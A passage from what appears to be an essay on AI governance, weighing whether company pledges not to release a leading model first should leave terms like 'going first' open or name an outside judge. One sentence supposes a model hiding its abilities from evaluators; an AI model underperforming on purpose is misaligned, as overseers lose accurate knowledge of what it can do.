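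Companies may also find an open pledge easier to sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might never agree on whether limited access counts, but all three could recognise the release of Fable 5.2 as going first, because it meets every definition that outsiders can apply. Israel and the United States could similarly agree that an open nuclear test counted as introduction while disagreeing about whether possession did. However, an open pledge works poorly in close cases, which are common when the leading companies are within a few points of one another. Carbon went first by one point on one definition, and a competitor would cite a lead like that as permission to follow.

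The case for leaving a term open is strongest when someone other than the pledger will define it. A pledge that names an outside judge can let that judge replace a test that is no longer useful or investigate a model that seems to be hiding its ability. The case is weaker for the act the pledge covers, the list of rivals and the notice period, because the company alone would decide what these mean at the moment it wanted to release a model.
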